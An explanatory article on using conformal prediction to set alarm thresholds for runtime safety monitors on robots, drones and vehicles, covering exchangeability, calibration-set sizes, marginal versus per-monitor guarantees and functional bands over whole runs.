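# Functional conformal prediction for flagging unsafe states in robots and vehicles, and the exchangeability assumption behind it

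## How a monitor's threshold is set from held-out runs

Functional conformal prediction is a statistical method for drawing a band around a family of curves so that a new curve of the same kind stays inside the band over its whole length with a probability the user picks in advance. In robotics and automated driving, researchers use it to decide how high a warning signal must climb to justify an alarm. Machine-learned control software can fail in more ways than its builders can list beforehand, so they attach a runtime monitor, a program that computes a danger score at every time step while the machine works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Conformal prediction computes that threshold from earlier runs and bounds the probability of one kind of error, either false alarms or missed dangers. The bound requires no model of the robot and holds even if the score measures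 danger poorly. It does assume that the runs are exchangeable, which means roughly that the earlier runs and the next one could just as well have come in any other order.

Conformal prediction predates its use on robots. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which trains a model once on one part of the data and calibrates it on another. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory of conformal prediction in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues later popularized conformal prediction in the United States, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

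### A robot that folds towels

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot that has to fold a red towel along its short side, then along its long side, and push it to the corner of the table. The robot's control policy was trained on human demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. It plans a short sequence of movements from the current camera images, carries out the first few, and plans again. A second neural network turns the images and the arms' positions into a single score, which tends to be low when the scene resembles the successful demonstrations and high when it does not. In one test, the left arm failed to complete the first fold, the score rose sharply past the threshold, and the monitor raised an alarm.

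A *run* (papers often say "rollout") is one complete execution of the task. The *calibration set* consists of held-out runs that the designer uses to compute the threshold. These runs are not used to train the policy or the score. For the towel task, Xu and colleagues used 30 successful runs, 7 to find the average course of the score and 23 to find how far above that average the score may rise in a successful run.

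Two error rates matter. The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe or successful runs in which an alarm sounds at any time, and its target level is α. The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe or failed cases in which no alarm sounds, with target level ε. Xu and colleagues set α = 0.05 and calibrated on successes only, which bounds false alarms and leaves the miss rate to experiment. (To bound misses, one calibrates on unsafe cases instead.)

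The false alarm rate is a share of successful runs, while the detection rate is a share of failed runs. In Xu and colleagues' 50 runs of the undisturbed towel task, the robot succeeded 96% of the time, so there were 48 successes and 2 failures. A 5% false alarm rate means an average of 2.4 false alarms in 48 successful runs, so even a monitor that caught both failures would average more false alarms than true ones.

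### What is wrong with tuning the threshold by hand

A designer could plot the scores of a few dozen runs and set the threshold just above the scores of the successful ones. A more systematic method is to plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successful runs it wrongly flags at each possible threshold. The designer then picks a point on the curve with an acceptable balance between the two. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that this procedure doesn't guarantee performance. The curve describes the validation runs, and new runs would give a somewhat different curve. A designer who takes the lowest threshold that still looks acceptable will tend to pick one that performed well on the validation runs partly by chance.

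Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse an abstract version of this recipe, which chooses the smallest threshold whose error rate on held-out data is at most α. Because that rate is only a noisy estimate of the true error rate, the recipe does not quite guarantee that the true rate is at most α. The correction moves the threshold by at most one place in a sorted list, but it requires an assumption about how the runs relate to one another.

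### Exchangeability

Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ are *exchangeable* when every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. For a monitor, these quantities are the calibration runs and the new run. Exchangeability means that if someone shuffled the runs and removed the dates, nothing in them would help a reader guess which one was new.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If each run has probability density f, the sequence z₁, …, zₙ has density f(z₁) · f(z₂) · … · f(zₙ), and reordering the runs doesn't change this product.

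Exchangeable runs need not be independent. Suppose a laboratory records all its runs, including the new one, on a single day, and the light that day varies by chance. Bad light raises the scores of all the runs, so a high score in one makes a high score in the next more likely. The runs can still be exchangeable, because no place in the sequence is special. Drawing runs without replacement from a fixed pool also gives a dependent but exchangeable list.

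Time steps within a run, however, are not exchangeable. The towel is flat at the start and folded at the end, so shuffling the steps would be noticeable. Each run therefore counts as one data point and must be reduced to one number.

The simplest such number is the run's peak score. With a constant threshold, the alarm sounds during a run if and only if the peak exceeds the threshold, so a bound on the peak covers every time step. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses a running total instead. Its detector, STAC, measures how much the robot's successive plans disagree where they overlap in time, and adds up the disagreement. The total can only grow, so its final value is also its peak, and each successful run contributes that one value to the calibration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same summing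 and thresholding to a range of other scores. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over time, which requires a different kind of number from each run but doesn't change the reasoning below.

### The rank argument

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the peak scores of n successful calibration runs, and Vₙ₊₁ the peak score of a new successful run. The same fixed rule computes each peak from its run, so if the runs are exchangeable, the peaks are too. We assume for now that no two peaks are equal.

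If we sort all n + 1 peaks from smallest to largest, then by exchangeability the new one has probability 1/(n + 1) of landing in any given place. This holds whether the peaks follow a bell curve, have a long tail of clumsy but successful runs, or have any other distribution.

Now set k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let the threshold be the k-th smallest of the n calibration peaks. The new peak exceeds that threshold exactly when it lands in place k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such places, so

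P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1) ≤ α,

with ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down. The probability that a successful run passes without an alarm, its *coverage*, is therefore exactly 1 − ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1). Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, prove this formula for split conformal prediction in general, and add that the coverage always lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The caution that conformal prediction builds in is thus slight once n is large. Ties between peaks can only make false alarms rarer, since the alarm requires the new peak to be strictly above the threshold.

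The following 19 peak scores are invented for illustration and sorted from lowest to highest: 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.7, 5.1, 5.8, 6.4. With α = 0.05, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the 19th and largest value, 6.4. A new successful run exceeds it only if its peak is the highest of all 20, which has probability 1/20. With α = 0.10, k = 18, so the threshold drops to 5.8 and the probability of a false alarm rises to 2/20. With α = 0.01, k rounds up to 20, so 19 scores are too few to supply a threshold.

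In that last case the rule sets the threshold to infinity. The monitor never sounds, which keeps the false alarm rate below 1% in the least useful way possible. A finite threshold needs k ≤ n, and this works out to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The minimum is 9 runs for α = 0.10, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. Above the minimum, the actual false alarm rate moves in a sawtooth, because the threshold can only sit on one of the calibration values. For α = 0.05:

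| Calibration runs (n) | Threshold | False alarm rate, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | infinite | 0 |
| 19 | largest value | 1/20 = 5.0% |
| 23 | largest value | 1/24 = 4.2% |
| 38 | largest value | 1/39 = 2.6% |
| 39 | second-largest value | 2/40 = 5.0% |
| 99 | fifth-largest value | 5/100 = 5.0% |

With 19 to 38 calibration runs, the threshold depends on a single run, the successful one with the highest value. If the top value in the example had been 9.0 instead of 6.4, the threshold would be 9.0, and the monitor would miss failures that peak at 7 or 8. The bound on false alarms holds either way, but a small calibration set can make the monitor worse at catching failures.

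The minimum matters in practice because successful runs on real hardware are expensive. Xu and colleagues used only 12 to 18 runs to set the width of several of their real-robot bands at α = 0.05. With 12 values, the highest available finite threshold is the largest value, and a new successful run exceeds it with probability 1/13, or 7.7%. With 18 values, the probability is 5.3%. A finite threshold therefore cannot guarantee the nominal 5% bound at these sample sizes. Xu and colleagues noticed that changing α between 0.01 and 0.10 had little effect on the real-robot results, which they attributed to the calibration quantile staying the same for small α when there are so few runs.

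By the same argument, a threshold tuned by hand on a few runs has a higher false alarm probability than its rate on those runs. Suppose a designer has 20 successful runs and picks the lowest threshold at which no more than one of them, 5%, sets off the alarm. That threshold is the 19th smallest value. A new run exceeds it by ranking 20th or 21st of 21, so the false alarm probability is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the 5% intended. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest value, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. The two methods nearly agree with several hundred runs, but 20 is a realistic number for a robot in a laboratory.

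So few runs can support a guarantee because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the guarantee is of an unusual type. Conformal prediction gives a *marginal guarantee*, an average over the draw of the calibration set as well as the draw of the new run. A designer who happens to calibrate on 19 unusually smooth runs gets a low threshold and a monitor that raises false alarms on more than 5% of successful runs for as long as it stays in use. Other designers, with rougher calibration runs, get fewer false alarms, and the 5% is the average across all of them. Certifying one fixed monitor with high confidence takes far more data. A monitor whose true false alarm rate is exactly 5% has about a one-in-five chance of raising no alarms in 30 independent successful runs, so 30 runs without an alarm do not prove that the rate is below 5%.

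### What the quality of the score changes

The guarantee holds even if a high score doesn't indicate danger. Suppose a score network output random numbers unrelated to the towel. After calibration at α = 0.05 with 19 runs, its monitor would sound in 5% of the successful runs, as guaranteed. It would also sound in only about 5% of the failed runs, so its miss rate would be 95% and it would be useless for detecting failures.

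The threshold controls one error rate, but the other depends on the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying conformal prediction, even though coverage holds for any choice. When Luo and colleagues calibrate on unsafe situations, the bound on misses holds even with a poor score, but false alarms increase. In Xu and colleagues' simulated task of a robot putting a square nut on a peg, two of the comparison scores classified most runs as successes because their values in failed and successful runs were too close together for any threshold to separate them well.

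The designer can use any score but must fix it before looking at the calibration runs. A network trained on those runs would fit them too closely and score them lower than new runs of the same quality. The threshold would then be too low, and the false alarm rate would exceed α. A milder mistake is to try two candidate scores on the calibration set and keep whichever looks better there. This also voids the guarantee, because the calibration runs helped choose the score and the new run did not. Comparing scores requires a separate set of runs, in addition to the 19 or more needed to set the threshold.

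## Bounding the share of unsafe situations that go unflagged

Missing an imminent collision is far worse for a driver than a false alarm, so the designer of a driver alert calibrates on unsafe cases. The rank argument then bounds the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate. Luo and colleagues presented a method of this kind at a robotics workshop in 2022 and extended it in their 2023 article.

The method assumes that the vehicle or robot already has a simulator or model that predicts a future state Y, such as the paths of the surrounding cars, from current observations. Z is the future state that actually follows. Both describe what happens if nobody intervenes, because an effective warning would prevent the accident.

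A *safety score* f(Z) measures how safe the true future is, for example by the distance to the nearest car. The situation counts as unsafe if f(Z) falls below a cutoff f₀ that the user chooses. Nobody knows Z when the monitor has to decide, so the monitor relies on a surrogate g(Y), a safety score computed from the predicted future. Where Y and Z are the same kind of object, g can simply be f applied to the prediction. Low values of f and g signal danger, the reverse of a danger score. The monitor must satisfy

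P(alert | f(Z) < f₀) ≥ 1 − ε.

An alert must therefore sound in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the situations that would turn out unsafe. This requirement applies to single situations, each with one prediction and one outcome, and not yet to a whole run.

### The algorithm and its bound

The algorithm discards the safe examples and keeps the surrogate scores of the M unsafe ones. It ranks each new situation's score among these, from most to least dangerous-looking, and breaks ties at random. It raises an alert if the rank is at most (1 − ε)(M + 1), so it stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past unsafe ones.

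Suppose that the new situation is in fact unsafe. If it is exchangeable with the M unsafe examples, its rank is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, M + 1. Fewer than ε(M + 1) + 1 of these ranks lie above the alert limit, and dividing by M + 1 gives

P(miss) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1).

The extra 1/(M + 1) comes from rounding. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, the designer runs the algorithm with ε = 0.05 − 1/(M + 1) instead of 0.05. With 30 unsafe examples, this is about 0.018, and the alert limit becomes 0.982 × 31 = 30.4. Only rank 31 is above that limit, so the monitor misses an unsafe situation only if that situation looks safer than all 30 examples. The probability of that is 1/31, or 3.2%.

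For a 5% miss rate (ε = 0.05), the adjusted ε is zero or negative with 19 or fewer unsafe examples, and the algorithm always raises an alert. Luo and colleagues found that modestly exceeding the minimum, with about 1.5/ε − 1 examples (about 30 in this case), was enough for good results in practice.

They also prove that no cleverer use of the ranks avoids this minimum. Any rule that guarantees a miss rate of ε from the ordering of M unsafe examples has a false alarm rate of at least

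1 − (M + 1)ε.

When the new situation is unsafe, each rank has probability 1/(M + 1), so a rule that stays silent at even one rank misses at least 1/(M + 1) of unsafe situations. If that exceeds the target ε, the rule can reduce the misses only by sounding the alarm at random some of the time, whatever the score. For example, with nine unsafe examples and a target of 5%, staying silent at one rank misses 10% of unsafe situations. To halve that, the rule must sound the alarm at random half the time, so at least half of safe situations trigger it. This lower limit on false alarms falls to zero once M reaches 1/ε − 1. Luo and colleagues prove the limit only for rules based on the ordering of the scores, but they conjecture that it also holds for rules that use the score values.

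### Driving and grasping

The driver alert used Trajectron++, an off-the-shelf neural network that predicts the paths of road users. The safety score was a weighted distance that treats a car in the direction of travel as closer than a car equally far to the side. The data came from two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore) and a Lyft collection (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds). Luo and colleagues drew one trajectory from each scene, shuffled the data into new calibration and test sets 100 times, and averaged the results.

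With 50 to 70 unsafe examples on nuScenes and about 50 on Lyft, the average miss rate stayed within the bound and came within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε. False alarms on nuScenes were generally well below 1%. These are good results for a predictor trained on a small academic dataset, but "unsafe" must have been a broad category. The nuScenes validation split, which supplied the calibration examples, has only 105 scenes, so at one trajectory per scene, 50 to 70 unsafe examples make up about half of the set or more. In most of them, the vehicle was presumably just close to another car, which is easier to predict than a crash.

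The grasping experiment used DexNet 4.0, a dataset of synthetic objects that a simulated two-fingered gripper tries to pick up. A neural network estimated the probability that each grasp would succeed, and this estimate served as g. A failed pick counted as unsafe. At ε = 0.05 the monitor missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful picks. At ε = 0.10 it missed 10%, and false alarms fell to 4%.

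Luo and colleagues then deliberately degraded the score by mixing in random noise, with a weight of one quarter and then one half, and finally replaced the network's estimate with pure noise. The miss rate stayed within the bound in every case. The false alarm rate rose with the noise and reached 90 to 95% for the purely random score. Because a random score doesn't distinguish failures from successes, the monitor stayed within the bound by flagging nearly everything.

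### When danger becomes more or less common

Designers often collect more dangerous situations than a vehicle would meet in ordinary use, because waiting for them to occur naturally takes too long. The miss bound still holds, because the algorithm sets its threshold using only the unsafe examples, and adding or removing safe ones doesn't change that threshold. The miss rate is the share of unsafe situations that go unflagged, so it doesn't depend on how common they are. Luo and colleagues checked this on nuScenes by deleting safe examples to raise the proportion of unsafe ones, and the results did not change qualitatively. Applying conformal prediction separately within each class is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

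The unsafe situations still have to resemble the calibration examples. The bound may well hold if accidents become twice as common because traffic has doubled. But if ice caused the increase, the predictor may respond differently to the new accidents, and the bound no longer applies.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how often unsafe situations occur. If 100 of 1,000 picks fail, the grasping monitor, which misses 5% of failures and flags 11% of successes, raises 95 genuine alarms and 99 false ones. If only 10 picks fail, the miss rate is the same, but more than nine in ten alarms are false.

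### How far thirty examples go

Luo and colleagues ask whether 30 dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system to a provable 5% miss rate. They answer yes, and the 1/31 above supports this because it is less than 5%. But the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over possible calibration sets. A company that calibrates once has only one set of 30 examples, and its miss rate with that set could exceed 5%.

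The threshold sits at the safest-looking of the 30 calibration examples, so the monitor misses any unsafe situation that looks safer than all of them. Its miss rate is above 5% exactly when none of the examples falls among the safest-looking 5% of all possible unsafe situations. If the examples are independent, the chance of this is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. So roughly one in five monitors built this way has a true miss rate above 5%, and by the same calculation about one in 24 has a miss rate above 10%.

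Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent data without ties, the coverage of a single calibrated predictor follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) states that when the threshold is the m-th of n sorted values, coverage follows Beta(m, n − m + 1). Setting m = n = 30 reproduces the 21%.

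A classical confidence bound addresses the single monitor directly. It keeps the true miss rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration examples. Luo and colleagues argue that such bounds need far more data, and illustrate this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed error rate can stray from the true one. It requires

M ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²),

which for ε = δ = 0.05 comes to about 600 unsafe examples, even if the monitor catches every one. On this comparison the conformal method wins by a factor of about 30, and the advantage grows as ε shrinks.

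However, this comparison overstates how many examples classical statistics needs, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the large random variation of error rates near one half, and error rates near zero vary much less. An exact calculation doesn't need that allowance. If the true miss rate is at least ε, the chance that M independent unsafe examples include no misses is at most (1 − ε)^M. Requiring this to be at most δ gives M ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − ε), so 59 examples are enough when ε = δ = 0.05. The requirement grows roughly as 1/ε, as it does for the conformal method. The exact calculation still requires 59 examples, against about 20 for the conformal method, because its guarantee holds for the particular monitor with 95% confidence.

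Luo and colleagues add that finding a good threshold should take at least as many examples as verifying a fixed one, and perhaps more. But the 59 examples already cover the choice of threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, prove that if the threshold is the k-th of n sorted scores from the class that matters, the probability that its true error rate exceeds ε is at most

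Σ (n choose j) (1 − ε)ʲ εⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n.

For k = n only the term (1 − ε)ⁿ remains. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) had already used the binomial distribution to derive a guarantee for split conformal prediction with the same two parameters, ε and δ. Conformal calibration and the classical bound therefore use the same sorted list of scores and differ only in which entry they take as the threshold.

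| Unsafe examples | Threshold at | Average miss rate | Chance that this monitor misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | safest-looking example | 1/20 = 5.0% | 38% |
| 30 | safest-looking example | 1/31 = 3.2% | 21% |
| 59 | third safest-looking | 3/60 = 5.0% | 43% |
| 59 | safest-looking example | 1/60 = 1.7% | 5% |
| 93 | second safest-looking | 2/94 = 2.1% | 5% |

The two rows for 59 examples show the choice. If an average miss rate of 5% is enough, the designer can use the third safest-looking example as the threshold. To be 95% confident that this particular monitor misses at most 5%, the designer has to use the safest-looking example and accept more false alarms; how many more depends on the score. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a procedure, the small-sample beta correction, that picks the threshold's place in the list from the requested error rate and δ. A variant applies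 the same guarantee to the error rate over a fixed number of future cases, which is closer to what an operator will observe.

Even with a lot of data, a single monitor can exceed a target miss rate that is guaranteed only on average. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points from the class whose error rate they wanted to limit. For each dataset, they took the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. A conformal threshold set for an average of 5% would do about the same, because its error rates also scatter around the target. Larger samples make the excess smaller. With 599 unsafe examples and an average miss rate of 5%, the miss rates of individual monitors have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points.

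In Luo and colleagues' results, the measured miss rate varies widely when calibration uses about 50 examples. Over 100 reshuffles of the Lyft data at ε = 0.06, its variance was 0.0014. They describe this as very low, but it is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points around a target of 6%. The limited test sets cause part of this variation, but calibrating on 50 examples would alone produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

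Luo and colleagues suggest that a guarantee on the average miss rate is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. Misses can cluster by chance, and if every car uses the same threshold, an unlucky calibration set also affects the whole fleet. A fleet calibrated on 30 examples would miss an average of about 320 in 10,000 unsafe situations over all possible calibrations. But there is a 21% chance that its own threshold leads to an expected total of more than 500, which gives the manufacturer good reason to pay for the other 29 examples.

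The average guarantee holds with certainty, whereas the classical bound fails with probability δ. It also needs only exchangeability between the calibration examples and each new case, while the binomial calculation needs independent examples from one distribution. The average is also the natural measure if many robots each calibrate their own monitor on separate data, since lucky and unlucky calibration sets balance out across the group.

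### Learning what is unsafe from a human

Luo and colleagues' method needs a formula for deciding afterwards whether a situation was unsafe, but for some tasks nobody can write one. For example, a person may feel that a drone is flying too close to a table without being able to name a minimum distance. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a person who watches runs, usually in simulation, and stops a run when it becomes unsafe. The last state of a stopped run is an *error state*. The method builds an alert from N error states and the states recorded in safe runs.

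For a new state x, the alert subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest error state. A low result means that x looks more like past errors than past safe behaviour, and the alert sounds when the result is at or below a threshold r. To set r, the designer computes the same difference for each of the N error states, using its nearest neighbour among the *other* error states, and sorts the results. The threshold is the k-th smallest result, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

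The error states are thus used both to define the score and to calibrate it. In split conformal prediction this would invalidate the guarantee, so the designer would have to set some error states aside. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by using *full conformal prediction*, which treats the new state and the old ones symmetrically. Its standard form compares each old error state with a pool that includes the new state, so the threshold has to be recomputed for every new state. With nearest-neighbour distances, the threshold can be computed in advance by leaving the new state out of the pool. Leaving it out can never shorten an old state's distance to its nearest neighbour, so the precomputed threshold is at least as high as the exact one. The alert therefore sounds at least as often as it would with the exact threshold, and the miss rate for a new error state stays at or below ε on average.

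The shortcut makes the alert slightly too cautious. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with safe states in the score and no ties, the average miss rate can fall below ε by at most 1/(N + 1) + 1/N. For N = 25 error states, that is just under 8 percentage points.

A second drawback is that the coverage of any single monitor is harder to bound. The binomial formula applies to split conformal prediction, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) noted that no comparable finite-sample results were known for other distribution-free methods. Feldman and colleagues therefore examined the spread by simulation. They built the monitor 1,000 times from fresh sets of 30 unsafe points and measured how many new unsafe points it covered. The coverage generally stayed near 1 − ε, and the distribution moved closer to that value with 60 and 120 points. This is reassuring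 for the toy distribution they used, but it does not give a 95% confidence bound for an actual drone.

### From one state to a whole run

A drone's monitor checks a new state many times a second, while the bound concerns a single error state. Successive states of a flight are strongly dependent, so one might expect to need a separate argument for time series. Feldman and colleagues need only one line of logic. A run that becomes unsafe ends in an error state. If no alert sounded at any time during the run, then none sounded at that final state. Hence

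P(no alert during the run | run becomes unsafe) ≤ P(no alert at the error state | run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε.

Dependence between time steps does not affect the bound, because calibration used one error state per run and the new run also contributes one. Alerts at earlier steps can only lower the miss rate.

A safe run, however, passes only if every one of its states stays clear of the threshold, so each extra time step is another chance for a false alarm, and the method does not bound the total.

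The bound also counts an alert at the error state itself as a success, however little time remains. Such an alert can still help if the person pressed stop when a collision looked imminent, because the error state then comes some time before the collision would. The designer can get the same effect by marking a state several steps before the failure as the error state.

To choose ε, one has to know how often the robot fails. Let β be the probability that a run becomes unsafe. The probability that a run becomes unsafe *and* gets no alert is at most εβ, so an operator who wants this below η should choose

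ε ≤ η/β.

A policy that fails in 52% of its runs needs ε = 0.096 to bring unflagged failures down to 5% of all runs. A policy that fails in 1% of its runs can reach 0.1% with ε = 0.10, which requires only nine error states, but collecting them takes about 900 runs. In general, collecting enough error states for a target η at failure rate β takes about 1/η − 1/β runs, so a more reliable robot reduces the work of collecting data by less than its larger ε suggests. In practice, β is estimated as the share of demonstration runs that failed, and Feldman and colleagues mention a more conservative upper bound on it as an alternative.

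### Tests on drones and a simulated aircraft

In the first test, a simulated quadcopter flew towards a goal past obstacles that its planner didn't know about. It used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short path ahead and carries out the first step. The unmodified planner crashed in 52% of the demonstration runs. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, none of the 50 test runs crashed without an alert, where the bound would have allowed about five on average. Feldman and colleagues then repeated the procedure 20 times with new data and 500 test runs, and the share of runs that crashed without an alert stayed within εβ for every ε they tried.

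They also compared the nearest-neighbour alert with standard classifiers, each calibrated by split conformal prediction. The classifiers trained on only 15 of the 25 unsafe runs, because calibration needed the other 10. At equal ε, the nearest-neighbour alert raised fewer false alarms than the neural networks and support vector machines. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did about as well once it gave equal weight to the two classes, so the advantage of reusing the data was modest.

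The second test used camera images. A neural network flew a simulated quadcopter through a gate, and one of the researchers watched 200 runs and stopped the 45 that seemed bound to miss it. Distances between raw images are a poor guide to safety, so Feldman and colleagues first compressed each image to 400 numbers by several methods. They fitted the alert on 30 unsafe and 100 safe runs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over 20 random splits. The average miss rate was below ε for every compression method. But each split left only 15 unsafe runs for testing, so one unflagged run changed the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points. With so little data, principal component analysis, a simple linear method, separated safe from unsafe runs best, giving fewer false alarms than a neural autoencoder or CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

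An alert can also trigger a change of plan. Feldman and colleagues let the simulated planner switch to a backup mode, which steered towards a recorded safe flight whenever the planned path entered the suspect region. At ε = 0.1, collisions fell from 52% to 14% in 50 runs. The product εβ, here 5.2%, is no longer a guaranteed bound on the collision rate, because a flagged run can still crash if the backup fails. Over a larger set of tests, the collision rate came close to εβ. Simply forbidding the planner to enter the region worked less well, with collisions in 32% of runs. The planner then flew different paths and made errors mostly near the corners of the obstacles, where the calibration data had none.

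To prepare for the flights on real hardware, one author reviewed 100 simulated flights through a room with a table, a ladder and a gate, and judged 52 of them unsafe. The modified planner then flew the real drone 30 times, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder. The danger measure usually stayed below the alert level, and Feldman and colleagues attribute the exceptions to differences between the simulator and the real drone. These flights support the backup mode but cannot confirm a miss rate, since that would take many real failures.

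In a follow-up study, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) build the lead time into the calibration. They consider a pilot who swings the rudder one way and then the other in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. The manoeuvre becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The alert must come at least 0.25 seconds before that, and a later alert counts as a miss. They calibrate on the observations made 0.25 seconds before failure in each of 50 unsafe simulated runs.

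A linear model predicted the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the nearest-neighbour score compared the predicted state with past failures. Over 10 datasets and 500 test runs, the average miss rate stayed below ε. Without the prediction step, the same score gave many more false alarms. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, did better still, but it depends directly on the 0.5 g rule and is available only where someone can write down such a rule.

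## Functional bands: one threshold curve for a whole run

A monitor that checks a safe run 100 times has 100 chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at each time step so that 5% of safe runs exceed it. If the steps were independent, 99.4% of safe runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) would set off the alarm at least once. Successive scores in a real run tend to be similar, which makes false alarms rarer than this, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

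A threshold has *pointwise coverage* if it limits the probability that a run's score crosses it at each individual time step, and *simultaneous coverage* if it limits the probability that the score crosses it at any point in the run. The false alarm rate counts an alarm at any step, so bounding it requires simultaneous coverage. One classical solution divides α by the number of steps, which works regardless of how the steps depend on each other. But with α = 0.05 and 100 steps, each step gets a target of 0.0005, and a finite conformal threshold at that level requires at least 1,999 calibration runs.

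Diquigiovanni and colleagues measured the gap between the two kinds of coverage on simulated curves. Their naive band ran from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the sample at each point in time, and they counted the new curves that stayed inside it from start to finish. With 18 sample curves, the naive band covered 41% of new curves when each curve was a smooth wave, and 5% when each consisted of many short stretches that varied independently. Conformal bands built from 18 curves covered about 90% in both settings, as intended.

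Even with 1,998 curves, the naive band covered only 67% of the waves and 23% of the more irregular curves. If independent checks each pass 90% of the time, 4 of them would all pass about as often as the band covered the waves, and 14 would all pass about as often as it covered the irregular curves. This fits the way the curves were made, from 4 and 13 random quantities respectively. A bootstrap method, which estimates the spread by resampling the data, came much closer to the target but still covered only 87% of the waves with the same number of curves.

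The 90% coverage of conformal bands is again an average over calibration sets. The coverage of individual bands had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with 18 curves and 1 point with 1,998.

### Building the band

Conformal prediction needs one number per run, and the peak score is only one possibility. Diquigiovanni and colleagues first compare the curve with a reference curve and then take the largest deviation. For a monitor that should react only to high scores, the steps are:

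1. Split the successful held-out runs at random into two parts.
2. From the first part, compute a reference curve μ(t), usually the mean score at each time step, and a positive *modulation function* s(t), which is larger where scores normally vary more.
3. For each of the n runs in the second part, compute the *run-level deviation*

   R = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).

4. Sort the n values of R and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. Call it q.
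5. Raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds μ(t) + q · s(t).

The threshold curve in the last step is the *functional band*. A run has R ≤ q exactly when its scaled excess is at most q at every time step, which is the same as score(t) ≤ μ(t) + q · s(t) for all t. So an alarm sounds at some point in the run if and only if R > q. If the new successful run is exchangeable with the n runs in the second part, its R is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and

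P(false alarm at any time) = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1) ≤ α,

apart from ties, which can only lower it. The number of time steps doesn't appear in the formula. Longer runs and more erratic scores tend to produce larger maxima in the calibration runs too, and these raise q by the right amount.

The same calculation at a single time step would give a smaller or equal multiplier, because a run's deviation at one step cannot exceed its maximum over all steps. The pointwise band therefore always lies inside the simultaneous band. The simultaneous band's guarantee covers the whole run, but any extra width makes failures harder to catch.

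The bound holds for any μ(t) and s(t), as long as the designer chooses them without using the second part of the runs. A badly chosen reference curve makes the deviations larger and the band wider, but it doesn't increase false alarms. Only the second part counts towards the minimum of 1/α − 1 runs, so an even split at α = 0.05 needs 38 successful runs in total. Diquigiovanni and colleagues used even splits and didn't determine which split works best.

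With μ(t) = 0 and s(t) = 1, R is the peak score, and the band is a constant threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this version and sets the threshold for each task at the 0.9 quantile of the peak scores. A constant threshold and a curved one can have the same bound on false alarms but detect different failures.

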